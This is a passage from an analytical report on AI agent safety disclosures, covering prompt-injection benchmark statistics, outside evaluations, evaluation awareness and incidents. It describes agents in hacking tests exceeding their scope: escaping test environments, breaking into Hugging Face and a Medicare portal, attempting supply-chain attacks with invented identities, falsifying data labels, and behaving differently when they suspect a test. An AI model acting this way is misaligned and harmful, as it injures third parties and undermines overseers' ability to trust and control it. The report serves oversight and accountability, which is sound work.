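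Dependence between attempts can also work in the attacker's favour. A person who learns from each failure has a better chance on the fiftieth attempt than on the first, so a formula based on the first attempt would underestimate the success rate over many attempts. Replaying a fixed list of attacks doesn't capture this learning.

A provider that reports no successful attacks may have tested too few attempts to show that the true success rate is low. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent attempts is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. A tester who sees no successes can therefore be 95 percent confident only that the true rate is below roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

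No attack succeeded against Opus 5 with auto mode in 1,290 attempts in July, but by the rule of three, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.23 percent. That limit is too low, because the ten attempts in each environment aren't independent. Counting each environment once gives 3/129, so up to 2.3 percent of similar environments might contain a weakness that ten attempts would expose. Both limits apply only to attacks like those in the sample, not to new kinds.

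In the pilot, Anthropic reported that mitigations cut the success rate of four browser-specific types of attack, such as instructions hidden in a tab's title, from 35.7 percent to 0. It didn't give the number of attempts, which may have been small. Five successes in 14 attempts would give a rate of 35.7 percent, as would ten in 28. If there were only 14 attempts, zero successes would be compatible with a true rate as high as about 19 percent.

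### OpenAI's 99.79 percent and Gray Swan's 8.5 percent

Two results in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card seem to contradict each other. On OpenAI's internal test of indirect injections, which arrive in content such as emails and web pages, the defence succeeded 99.79 percent of the time, up from 96.23 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the attack success rate was 8.5 percent, down from 27.0 percent.

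Converting the defence rates into attack success rates makes the progress easier to see. Attacks on Sol succeeded 3.77 percent of the time and attacks on Astra 0.21 percent, an 18-fold reduction, although the defence rate rose by only three and a half points. OpenAI also reports a 99.99 percent defence rate against direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-ranking instructions. That result has little bearing on an agent that reads a stranger's email, where an attack would be indirect. In the 2025 competition, attempts to extract confidential information succeeded 7.8 percent of the time when direct and 29.8 percent when indirect.

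Gray Swan's 8.5 percent is the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged across scenarios, while OpenAI's 0.21 percent is an average over single queries. Fifteen independent attempts at 0.21 percent each would give about a 3 percent chance of at least one success, so the number of attempts explains much of the gap but not all. An 8.5 percent chance within 15 attempts implies a success rate of at least 0.6 percent per attempt, and probably more, because some scenarios are easier to break than others. Gray Swan's attacks were therefore roughly three times as effective per attempt as OpenAI's own, or more.

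OpenAI's internal test for indirect prompt injection uses GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI built. In a copy of a Gray Swan competition, OpenAI found that GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84 percent of scenarios, compared with 13 percent for human red-teamers. But OpenAI trained Astra to resist GPT-Red, and models tend to do best against attackers they were trained against. For some of its jailbreak tests, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker not used in training. It doesn't mention doing this for the indirect injection test.

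OpenAI's internal test and Gray Swan's benchmark rank three OpenAI models in opposite orders. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) lists internal attack rates of 3.77 percent for Sol, 3.32 percent for the smaller Terra and 2.94 percent for Luna, which makes Sol the weakest of the three. On Gray Swan's benchmark, Sol was the strongest, with an attack rate of 20.0 percent within 15 attempts, followed by Terra at 30.4 percent and Luna at 43.9 percent.

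### How Gray Swan's benchmark works

Gray Swan gets its attacks from public competitions, which it runs with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart CAISI and several AI companies. CAISI also calls these attacks "agent hijacking", which is a useful search term. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) describes one competition, in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. All the models were vulnerable, and some strategies worked across 21 of the 41 scenarios and against several families of models.

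By coincidence, the highest rate in that competition was also 8.5 percent, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. That figure is the share of all attempts that succeeded when people attacked the model live, so it isn't comparable to Astra's 8.5 percent.

For the benchmark, Gray Swan removes duplicate attacks, keeps those that worked on many models and replays them against new models. This makes the comparison fairer than a live contest, in which better attackers may happen to pick one model over another. But it puts models from the original competition at a disadvantage, because people had tailored attacks to them. Anthropic therefore stopped reporting results for those models, including some of its own.

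Gray Swan keeps changing the attacks to prevent saturation. Anthropic stopped reporting ART because its models had achieved perfect or near-perfect scores for several releases, and OpenAI has dropped two of its own injection tests for the same reason. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists six rounds of the competition between late 2025 and August 2026. Readers therefore need to know which version of the benchmark a score comes from. The following table shows the estimated chance that an attack succeeds at least once in 15 attempts.

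| Model | Early 2026 version (1,130 attacks), percent | Version with April's attacks added (about 1,800 attacks), percent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Not reported | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 4.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8 | 6.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not reported | 8.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0 | 27.0 |

All the models with two results did worse on the newer version. On that version, Astra's 8.5 percent is less than twice Opus 5's result. Comparing it with Opus 5's 2.0 percent from the July card, which used the older version, would make Astra seem more than four times as vulnerable.

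Even the 4.8 and 8.5 percent figures aren't fully comparable. They come from separate documents, and the sets of attacks differed slightly, with 1,804 for Anthropic and 1,810 for OpenAI. Gray Swan tested Opus 5 with Anthropic's general blocking classifiers but without protections specific to prompt injection. It tested a "safeguards-enabled" version of Astra, and OpenAI doesn't explain which safeguards that included. If they included protections against prompt injection, the comparison favors Astra, because Opus 5 was tested without the additional probes it has in many of Anthropic's products.

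The number of scenarios is also small, at 37 in Anthropic's version. If OpenAI's had the same number, 8.5 percent equals about three scenarios that always fail and 4.8 percent about two. Opus 5 is probably the more resistant model, but the difference is so small that a few new scenarios could reverse the order, and there is no published margin of error. The gap between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol is much more convincing.

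Anthropic writes in the Fable 5.1 card that all its models are substantially more robust than other frontier models, the best of which was Gemini 3.7 Flash at 9.2 percent. The comparison evidently left out Astra, which had a better result of 8.5 percent. Fable 5, at 6.5 percent, has a fairly modest lead over Astra.

An average can also differ widely from the rate for a customer's particular use. Fable 5.1's overall rate of 1.0 percent within 15 attempts combines 0.0 percent for tool use, 0.3 percent for coding and 4.1 percent for operating a computer through the screen. The 4.1 percent is more relevant to someone who wants an agent to click through a webmail page, while the tool-use result applies to a developer who connects the agent to email through a tool.

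For newer models, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is a better place to start than two providers' system cards, because Gray Swan runs the tests itself and publishes all the results. It keeps the test items private so that they don't end up in training data. By early December 2026, the tracker included version 2.0 of the indirect injection benchmark and a report on GPT-6.2 Astra, Astra's successor. Gray Swan has also organised a bounty for attacks on agents in the harnesses that companies ship, which should be closer to what customers use than a test of the model with its protections removed.

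### Why a test result is not a breach rate

Suppose a user's agent reads three malicious emails a year, a number I made up for illustration. If each succeeds independently 0.21 percent of the time, the chance of at least one successful attack that year is about 0.6 percent. At 16.7 percent, it is about 42 percent. The risk also depends on how many attacks the agent meets, which none of these tests measures. An agent that only opens an internal calendar may meet none, while anyone can send an attack to a shop's support inbox.

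Users' risks aren't independent of one another either. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that obeys it. Probably none will obey if the email uses one of the many tricks that the model resists, but most might if it uses one that works reliably, at least until the provider notices and blocks it. A success rate of 0.21 percent therefore doesn't mean that about two of those thousand users will be compromised.

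Real attackers also face obstacles that test attackers don't. They usually can't see the user's instructions or the agent's safeguards, and each failed attempt increases the chance of detection. This should make ordinary attacks less successful than those in the tests, whose designers chose attacks already known to work. But a determined attacker can subscribe to the same product, practise on it in private, and then send only the version of the attack that works.

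Some successful injections also do little damage. Anthropic found that all the attacks that succeeded against Fable 5 with safeguards on were in low-severity scenarios. A successful attack in one of Gray Swan's scenarios, which involve irreversible harm such as data theft and unauthorised payments, would be much more serious.

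## Checking disclosures against outside tests and incidents

Providers choose most of the tests in their system cards, run them and decide which results to publish. Outsiders can check those choices against four kinds of evidence, although providers have some influence over nearly all of it.

| Evidence | Who chooses the scope | Who controls access | Who can withhold results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside test printed in a system card | The evaluator, within the time and access it gets | The provider | The provider, which decides what goes into the card |
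| Report that an evaluator publishes itself | The evaluator | The provider, if the test comes before release | The evaluator, and the provider if their agreement allows it |
| Independent security research | The researcher | Nobody in particular, once the product is on sale | The researcher, who may wait until the provider has fixed the flaw |
| Incident disclosure | Whoever investigates | Whoever holds the logs | The operator and the victim, each for what only they know |

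Limited access to a model restricts what an outside evaluator can conclude. For the GPT-6 Astra card, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days, and on two of them it had fast access to a version whose written reasoning it could read. It couldn't read GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so for some comparisons it had to use the older GPT-5.5. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. OpenAI also printed Apollo's view that Astra's low rates are not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction, because of the short testing period and how often Astra suspected a test. In May, Apollo Research (2026) had argued that outside evaluators need access to a model's internal workings as well as its text, and that without that access they may soon be unable to verify safety claims about loss of control.

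Evaluators that publish their own reports can include more detail. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking ability, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34. This supports OpenAI's decision to treat Astra as much more dangerous in cybersecurity. Astra solved more of the challenges Irregular labelled "Hard" (39 percent) than of those it labelled "Medium" (30 percent), so the labels are a poor guide to difficulty. Irregular worked with OpenAI on the evaluation and thanks it for its commitment to testing, but doesn't say who paid or whether OpenAI reviewed the text.

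The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, is in a stronger position because it publishes on models from many developers. But it describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as a voluntary collaboration, which suggests either company could stop giving it early access.

Independent security researchers don't need such an arrangement, because they can use the product as any customer would. Johann Rehberger obtained a copy of Operator's standing instructions this way. Such researchers can show that a particular attack works, but they rarely have the provider's data on how often it succeeds.

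### AISI's supply-chain test

In a supply-chain attack, an attacker inserts malicious code into software that other people build on. AISI designed its test of Astra after several models tried such attacks on real open-source projects during hacking exercises.

AISI gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left an internet connection on by accident. Other language models simulated the whole environment, including the output of every command, so Astra couldn't affect any real system. AISI also turned off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which normally block this kind of activity.

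According to the card, Astra went out of scope and attacked in 60 of 499 runs (12 percent) when its instructions didn't mention whether the internet was in bounds. After AISI changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, this happened in 2 of 500 runs. Similarly, dots handled permission changes better when the changes were explicit. Anyone who configures an agent should write down what is off limits, even if it seems obvious.

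In a subset of runs chosen because attacks were more likely, Astra considered the scope of its task every time. It often asked for permission (81 percent), but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27 percent). Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* that the automated reply told the model to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as permission, even after noting that no human had written it. If a developer leaves Google's placeholder code in a product, an agent receives a similar automatic reply, "CONTINUE".

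AISI published its own account on 28 September in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) and a 32-page technical report. Its figures differ from those in the system card.

| Source and setting | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's card, scope not explicit | 60 of 499 runs (12.0 percent) | Not given |
| OpenAI's card, scope explicit | 2 of 500 runs (0.4 percent) | Not given |
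| AISI's report, full attacks | 29.2 percent | 6.3 percent |
| AISI's report, ten scenarios most likely to trigger attacks | 26 of 50 runs (52 percent) | Not given |
| The same ten scenarios with clearer scope | 4 of 49 runs (8.2 percent) | Not given |

AISI's 29.2 percent counts only complete attacks, so a stricter definition of an attack can't explain why it is so much higher than the card's 12 percent. AISI probably used a different set of runs, or found more attacks when it reviewed the runs. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), researchers sorted the runs by hand afterwards into stages, from creating a fake identity to delivering malicious code. The rate depends so heavily on the choice of scenarios that none of these figures is an estimate for ordinary use.

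AISI also tested whether Astra would sabotage AI safety research without any prompting and found no instances.

### The launch announcement beside the card

In its safety overview, published at launch on 3 September, OpenAI describes Astra as better than Sol at "staying within its authorized scope". Astra did worse than Sol when AISI tested this, and the overview doesn't mention AISI.

OpenAI did disclose the AISI findings in the full card, which the overview links to. The card's change log doesn't list the section as a later addition, so it was probably there on release day. But the card gives AISI's supply-chain results for Astra alone. AISI published the comparison with Sol 25 days later. Until then, even someone who read the whole card would have had little reason to suspect that Astra was more than four times as likely as its predecessor to carry out such an attack. OpenAI may not have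 had the comparison when it wrote the card.

The overview's claim has some support. In OpenAI's honeypot test, also a hacking exercise, Sol often attacked the forbidden system and Astra never did. Astra may have learned to leave the test's own infrastructure alone without extending that caution to software projects on the wider internet, which could explain the opposite results. OpenAI writes that it didn't build training environments to target the honeypot test, though it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. Astra, as the more capable model, may also have completed attacks that Sol would have started and abandoned. In either case, a general statement that a model is "better aligned" can hide a contrary result.

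The omission matters most to people who will never read a system card because they aren't OpenAI's customers. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* calls AISI's evaluation especially relevant to open-source maintainers. They would have to spot the malicious code even if they had never used an OpenAI model.

### When a model suspects a test

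Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise when someone is testing it. Signs of it may appear in the model's written reasoning or only in its internal activity. If the model behaves better when it suspects a test, the results in its system card will overstate how well it behaves in ordinary use.

A simple formula shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a model misbehaves at rate s when it suspects a test and at rate r when it does not, and suspects a test in a share a of the runs. The measured rate is then

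a × s + (1 − a) × r

In an invented example, a model misbehaves in 1 percent of runs when it suspects a test (s) and 10 percent when it doesn't (r). If it suspects a test in 96 percent of test runs, the tester will measure a rate of about 1.4 percent. In real use, where the model might suspect a test only 1 percent of the time, the rate would be about 9.9 percent. A larger sample helps less than one might expect, because only 40 of 1,000 test runs would show how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. If it never misbehaved in those 40, r could still be as high as about 7 percent.

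AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) does report the 96 percent figure. It is the share of cases in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Considering a possibility is weaker than believing it, and if the model raised the same possibility almost as often during real work, its behaviour in tests could still be a fair guide to how it behaves in that work.

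OpenAI's data suggest that models' reasoning shows signs of test awareness less often in real work than in simulations. In OpenAI's simulation of employees' past Codex tasks, these signs appeared in 9.6 percent of cases for Astra and 2.8 percent for Sol. The rate in the original conversations, which came from several models, was 0.76 percent. When OpenAI removed every task in which either model showed these signs, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53 percent fewer on the full set. Expressed test awareness therefore doesn't seem to explain the improvement.

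This check can't remove suspicions that a model never writes down. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3 percent of interactions. For its predecessor, the figures were 72 percent and 11 percent. Both changes make written reasoning less useful as a sign of what a model has noticed.

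There is also evidence that awareness of being tested changes models' behaviour. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that models did more covert harm when researchers removed their awareness of a test and less when researchers added it. Using tools that read the model's internal activity, Anthropic found awareness connected to a concrete choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that Anthropic barely estimates how those choices differed from what the model would otherwise have done. The objection is fair, because readers can't correct the results for awareness without knowing in which direction and by how much it changed the model's choices.

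Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse, because it may see no harm in attacking victims it thinks are fictional. Astra often considered that AISI's environment might be a simulation, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in it. If Astra attacked only when it had rightly concluded that nothing was real, AISI's results would be much weaker evidence of how it behaves outside tests.

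The best evidence against dismissing the results on these grounds comes from an incident with real victims, described below. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated that incident in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. As in the original incident, Claude Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other providers, and recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model mentions a simulation.

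Good results deserve more suspicion than bad ones because a model may behave well only because it suspects it is being tested. Astra may have scored perfectly on the honeypot test out of real restraint or because it suspected a trap. OpenAI found that Astra reasoned about how it was being tested much more often in that test than in the simulated Codex tasks. The 60 attacks in AISI's test at least show that the model can choose to attack.

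### The Hugging Face breach

Incidents show what a provider knew before it had to publish anything. The best-documented incident began during tests of hacking ability inside OpenAI and ended in the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI's technical report traces the first signs to training runs in May. Agents that couldn't complete their tasks began using a shared service for software packages to leave messages for one another, and some used it to reach the internet. An internal team saw some of this around 26 May. In late June, agents took over the service. A security alert on 27 June led staff to the activity, but they advised that the test could continue. The service crashed on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline the next day and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

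On 8 July the agents found another way out. They were looking for solutions to their assigned benchmark and inferred that Hugging Face might have them. By 13 July they had run code on Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

According to Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the victim, Hugging Face, was the first to disclose the attack by autonomous AI agents, on 16 July. OpenAI then got in touch to ask whether it was affected. It started investigating its own agents on 19 July and learned that they were responsible on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

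OpenAI published its first notice quickly, on 21 July, one day after making the connection, but the notice was incomplete. OpenAI (2026) named GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", then explained a week later that the second model was a research prototype it had never meant to release. The original notice did not mention what happened in May or the alert in June. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff revealed the earlier activity at the Black Hat security conference in August. In its full report, published on 26 August, OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

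| Event | When it happened | When the operator noticed | First public account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents at OpenAI exchange messages and reach the internet | 8 to 26 May | Around 26 May | August, at Black Hat |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | 8 to 13 July | 19 July | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July |
| Agents in AISI's tests target real people | 25 to 28 July | 28 July | 4 August |

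In early July, an outsider could have learned from AISI's published evaluations that Sol could sustain long and complex hacking operations if asked to. Only people inside OpenAI knew that the company's agents were already leaving their test environment without being asked, and apparently some who needed to know did not. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't grasped the significance of the messages between agents.

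Early news coverage was also unreliable. The small security site breached.company, which corrected its own reporting, found that most outlets had described a single agent acting over one weekend. It lists four accounts that agree on the forensics: one each from OpenAI, Hugging Face and the maker of the compromised service, and one from an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research. The researchers worked on site without payment, which makes their account more independent than a commissioned one, although they needed OpenAI's permission for access.

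### AISI's own incident

Four days after OpenAI's notice, agents in one of AISI's evaluations began to attack real targets. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to pressure one of them into accepting the code. A human maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

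AISI's set-up contributed to this. It deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' cyber classifiers. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its task. AISI says the mistake doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents did the same in some runs with correct instructions.

An outsider could have predicted part of this from AISI's 21 July study of cheating across its hacking evaluations. In it, AISI described another test that was impossible because it was misconfigured. The model in that test ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. AISI also warned that its monitor might miss some cheating, so its counts were lower bounds. AISI still kept internet access open for the tests that began to go wrong on 25 July.

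AISI contained the incident within about an hour of finding it and published its report a week later. On 23 October it added an investigation of the model's behaviour, and Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) the same day. Anthropic gives the same count of nine runs out of 43. Readers can therefore compare accounts of the same events from two organisations with different interests.

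AISI paused its most dangerous hacking evaluations after the incident. By 1 October, it had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and was resuming most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The safer methods can make the results less reliable. AISI simulated everything in the Astra test for security reasons, and flaws in the simulation gave the model clues that it was in one.

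### Cases that came out late

Other incidents took longer to become public. Fortune reported that by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. In one case from June, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI didn't tell the Australian government until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident unacceptable.

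During July and August, even the owner of the portal couldn't have learned of the breach from OpenAI. A company deciding that summer whether to give an OpenAI agent access to its systems would have known less about recent failures than it would in October, even if it had read every guide and system card. A provider may need weeks to investigate before it can publish a reliable account, but it can send the victim a short private notice sooner. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face within about a day of starting its investigation.

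Anthropic had also reported incidents from its own cybersecurity evaluations before AISI published its report on 4 August. AISI's September post on Astra cites these, along with a 5 August Reuters story about a Meta model that hacked another company during testing. Agents taking unsanctioned action in hacking tests is therefore a problem across the industry, and if another provider hasn't published an incident, that is weak evidence that none has happened.

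AISI and OpenAI both report that newer models are becoming harder to monitor, so some future incidents may go unnoticed by the provider itself.

### The labs' reply

OpenAI's main defence is that these were internal tests with reduced safeguards. The models in the Hugging Face incident ran without the cyber classifiers, standing instructions and automatic review of actions that OpenAI's products have. *Path to Astra* adds that OpenAI has since tested this and believes its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the breach. AISI similarly says of its own incident that the configurations it tested aren't on sale, and that it sees no clear indication of similar behaviour outside testing.

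This is fairly reassuring for someone who uses ChatGPT to sort email. An ordinary task gives an agent no reason to hack anything, and several protections would hinder it if it tried. The result of OpenAI's retrospective test is also plausible, because a cyber classifier should catch an open attack on another company's servers.

The reply is weaker for developers who build their own products, because they have to supply some of the missing protections themselves and GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market when it took part in the breach. The reply also doesn't cover Hugging Face or the maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive. They were exposed to the models when the models had the fewest protections, and they had not agreed to use them.

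Providers are also inconsistent if they use this argument only for bad results. OpenAI ran the honeypot test without production safeguards and presents Astra's perfect score as some evidence that the model is better aligned. If good behaviour without safeguards counts in a model's favour, the attacks that Sol and Mythos 5 carried out with their safeguards off must count against them.

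## What the industry leaves out and how documentation could be standardised

Most of the documents discussed so far come from OpenAI and Anthropic because they publish more about their agents than most other companies do. The 2025 AI Agent Index shows that many other products have no published safety results for a reader to compare with outside tests.

### What the 2025 index found

Staufer and colleagues began with 95 candidates and kept the 30 that met their criteria for autonomy, importance and public availability. Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each product, 1,350 in total, and a second person reviewed every entry. They relied on public documents and on what they could see in the products' interfaces, and did not test how the agents behave. In December 2025 they sent the companies draft entries and gave them four weeks to make corrections. Only 23 percent responded,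 and four of the 30 provided substantive comments.

The researchers found no public information for 227 fields, including 135 of the 240 fields about safety. This left 56 percent of the safety fields empty, compared with about 8 percent of the others.

Staufer and colleagues recorded eight safety fields for each product: guardrails, sandboxing, the kinds of risk assessed, internal safety results, third-party testing, benchmark scores, bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who report flaws) and known incidents. Companies published policies more often than results. Fifteen of the products were covered by a published safety framework, and 18 had a bug bounty or another channel for reporting flaws. But they found no internal safety results for 25 products, and documented third-party testing for only three: Claude, ChatGPT and Codex.

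The most autonomous products were not much better documented. AI Agent Index's *Further Details* counts 13 highly autonomous agents, only four of which came with any safety evaluation of the agent itself: ChatGPT agent, Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

The type of product also made a difference. Autonomy levels in the following table run from 1, where the user directs the work, to 5, where the user only observes.

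| | Chat agents | Browser agents | Enterprise agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of products | 12 | 5 | 13 |
| Usual autonomy level | 1 to 3 | 4 to 5 | 1 to 2 during design, 3 to 5 once running |
| Safety fields with no public information | 42 of 96 (44 percent) | 24 of 40 (60 percent) | 69 of 104 (66 percent) |

Browser and enterprise agents operate with less human involvement than chat agents, and their documentation leaves out more information. This may be because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which already write system cards for their models, make several of the chat agents, while makers of enterprise platforms mostly offer security certificates instead, as HubSpot does for Breeze.

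Three more empty fields among the five browser agents would reverse the order of browser and enterprise agents. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, the press release of February 2026, used an earlier count that had the opposite order, with 64 percent for browser agents and 63 percent for enterprise agents. It gave a total of 198 empty fields, compared with 227 in the paper, and counted five agents with known security incidents or concerns, compared with eight in the paper. The paper is the better source for figures from the index.

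### The case of Perplexity Comet

In July 2025, the AI search company Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent. Perplexity advertises it for tasks "from wrangling inboxes to ordering groceries". The AI Agent Index page *Comet* has nothing under sandboxing, internal safety results, third-party testing or benchmarks. The other four safety fields list defences against prompt injection, a statement that Perplexity assesses the risk of such attacks, a bug bounty, and vulnerabilities reported by outsiders, including one found by Brave, which makes a rival browser.

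Comet has four of eight fields empty, slightly fewer than the average of 4.8 for browser agents in the index. Yet Staufer and colleagues single it out for combining the highest autonomy in the index with minimal safety disclosure. Both can be true because the count gives a bug bounty the same weight as a set of test results, while the missing test results matter far more to someone deciding whether to give Comet access to their inbox.

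In one case, the field was empty even though the work had been done. According to Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026), Perplexity hired the security company to attack its Comet browser before launch. In an April 2025 audit, Trail of Bits found four techniques that could get the agent to send a user's Gmail messages to an attacker. Perplexity's head of security says the work helped the company close the gaps before release. Trail of Bits published its account on 20 February 2026, seven weeks after the index's cutoff and on the same day as the Cambridge press release.

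The entry "None found" for third-party testing was therefore accurate, but readers could wrongly take it to mean that nobody outside Perplexity had tested Comet. The audit also doesn't show that Comet was safe. Trail of Bits describes attacks that worked but gives no success rate before or after the fixes, and researchers found more prompt-injection flaws after launch.

The entry on approvals is more doubtful. It reads "Not applicable", and the annotators noted that they hadn't seen Comet ask for approval. But LatestLY's *Perplexity Comet Update* reports that Perplexity's chief executive had announced permission requests for sensitive actions in November 2025, before the cutoff. TechRadar's *Perplexity upgrades Comet to multitask across your tabs* explains that Comet asks before clicking links or filling in forms, and that the user's answer applies for the rest of the task. Morales's *Managing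 Comet Assistant permissions*, apparently a copy of a Perplexity help article, describes a setting that businesses can use to let employees' agents act without confirmation. Comet did have approvals, but a single approval for a whole task protects an inbox much less than a request before each message.

The index also has no official description of how Comet identifies itself to websites. Others have reported that it uses the same identifying text as an ordinary Chrome browser. Amazon objected that Comet did not identify itself as an agent, and went to court. In March 2026, a court temporarily barred Perplexity's shopping agent from Amazon's site, but an appeals court overturned the ban in August (PYMNTS, 2026, *Appeals Court Overturns Ban on Perplexity AI Shopping Agents on Amazon*). The appeals court held that the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction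 blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). Amazon has since accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*).

Website owners could have learned from documentation what was visiting their sites, though documentation alone wouldn't have settled whether Amazon may exclude agents. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, attached a cryptographic signature to each request so that a site could verify where it came from.

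### What the counts can hide

A filled field in the index can be weak evidence because its contents may be only loosely about the product. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight safety fields, but in the sample entry that Staufer and colleagues print, four of those fields cite the system card for a model, Claude Opus 4.5. The third-party testing field lists a Gray Swan benchmark of that model's tool use. The annotators' instructions excluded evaluations of a model alone unless something connected them properly to the agent.

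This probably explains a discrepancy in the totals. Staufer and colleagues found no information on third-party testing for 23 agents, which leaves seven, but they describe such testing as documented for only three. Claude Code isn't one of the three, although its field is filled. The evidence for the others among the seven may be similarly indirect.

The best-known finding, that only four agents had their own system cards, also depends on what counts as an agent's own card. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers write that only two products, ChatGPT agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, had a dedicated card. The higher number presumably includes agents that providers covered in a model's card or an addendum. OpenAI's dots, whose tests are in an appendix to the GPT-6 Astra card, would count only under the looser definition. That definition is better here, because an appendix with tests in the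 product's own harness is more useful than a separate card without them.

The AI Agent Index describes products as they were on 31 December 2025, and its website still had that edition in June 2026. OpenAI has since withdrawn ChatGPT agent and Agent Builder, so two of the 30 entries and one of the four system cards describe products that people can no longer use. New evidence has also appeared, including the dots appendix, Anthropic's browser tests and Gray Swan's tracker. Most of it concerns companies that already disclosed more than their competitors, so a new edition might show a wider gap between them and the rest.

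The earlier edition is a poor baseline because it covered a wider range of systems. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) documented 67 systems as of the end of 2024, including robots, research prototypes and specialised programming agents. More than a quarter came from universities. The 2025 edition covers only general-purpose products that people can use without engineering skills.

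| | First index, end of 2024 | Second index, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | 67 | 30 |
| Fields for each system | 33 | 45 |
| Published safety policy or framework | 13 (19 percent) | 15 (50 percent) |
| Internal safety results | 5 (7 percent) | 5 (17 percent) |
| External safety testing | 6 (9 percent) | 3 (10 percent) |
| Response rate from developers | 36 percent | 23 percent |

The share with internal results more than doubled, but the number stayed at five, so much of the apparent improvement could come from dropping small projects that had never published a safety evaluation. Staufer and colleagues attribute the lower response rate to the loss of academic developers, who had replied more often, so it doesn't clearly show that companies became less cooperative.

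Scores for whole companies are just as hard to compare over time. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) rates 13 developers on 100 indicators, mostly about their main models and company practices, so it covers agents only indirectly. The mean score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in December 2025, but Stanford CRFM had made several indicators stricter and added four companies it had not rated before, which scored between 14 and 32. The nine companies rated in both years averaged about 50 in 2025. Leaving out the newcomers therefore removes roughly half of the fall, and the stricter indicators may account for some of the rest.

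Other evidence points more clearly to a decline. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a transparency report fell from 74 to 30 percent. Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that Meta released no technical report for its flagship model, Llama 4.

### Is voluntary disclosure working?

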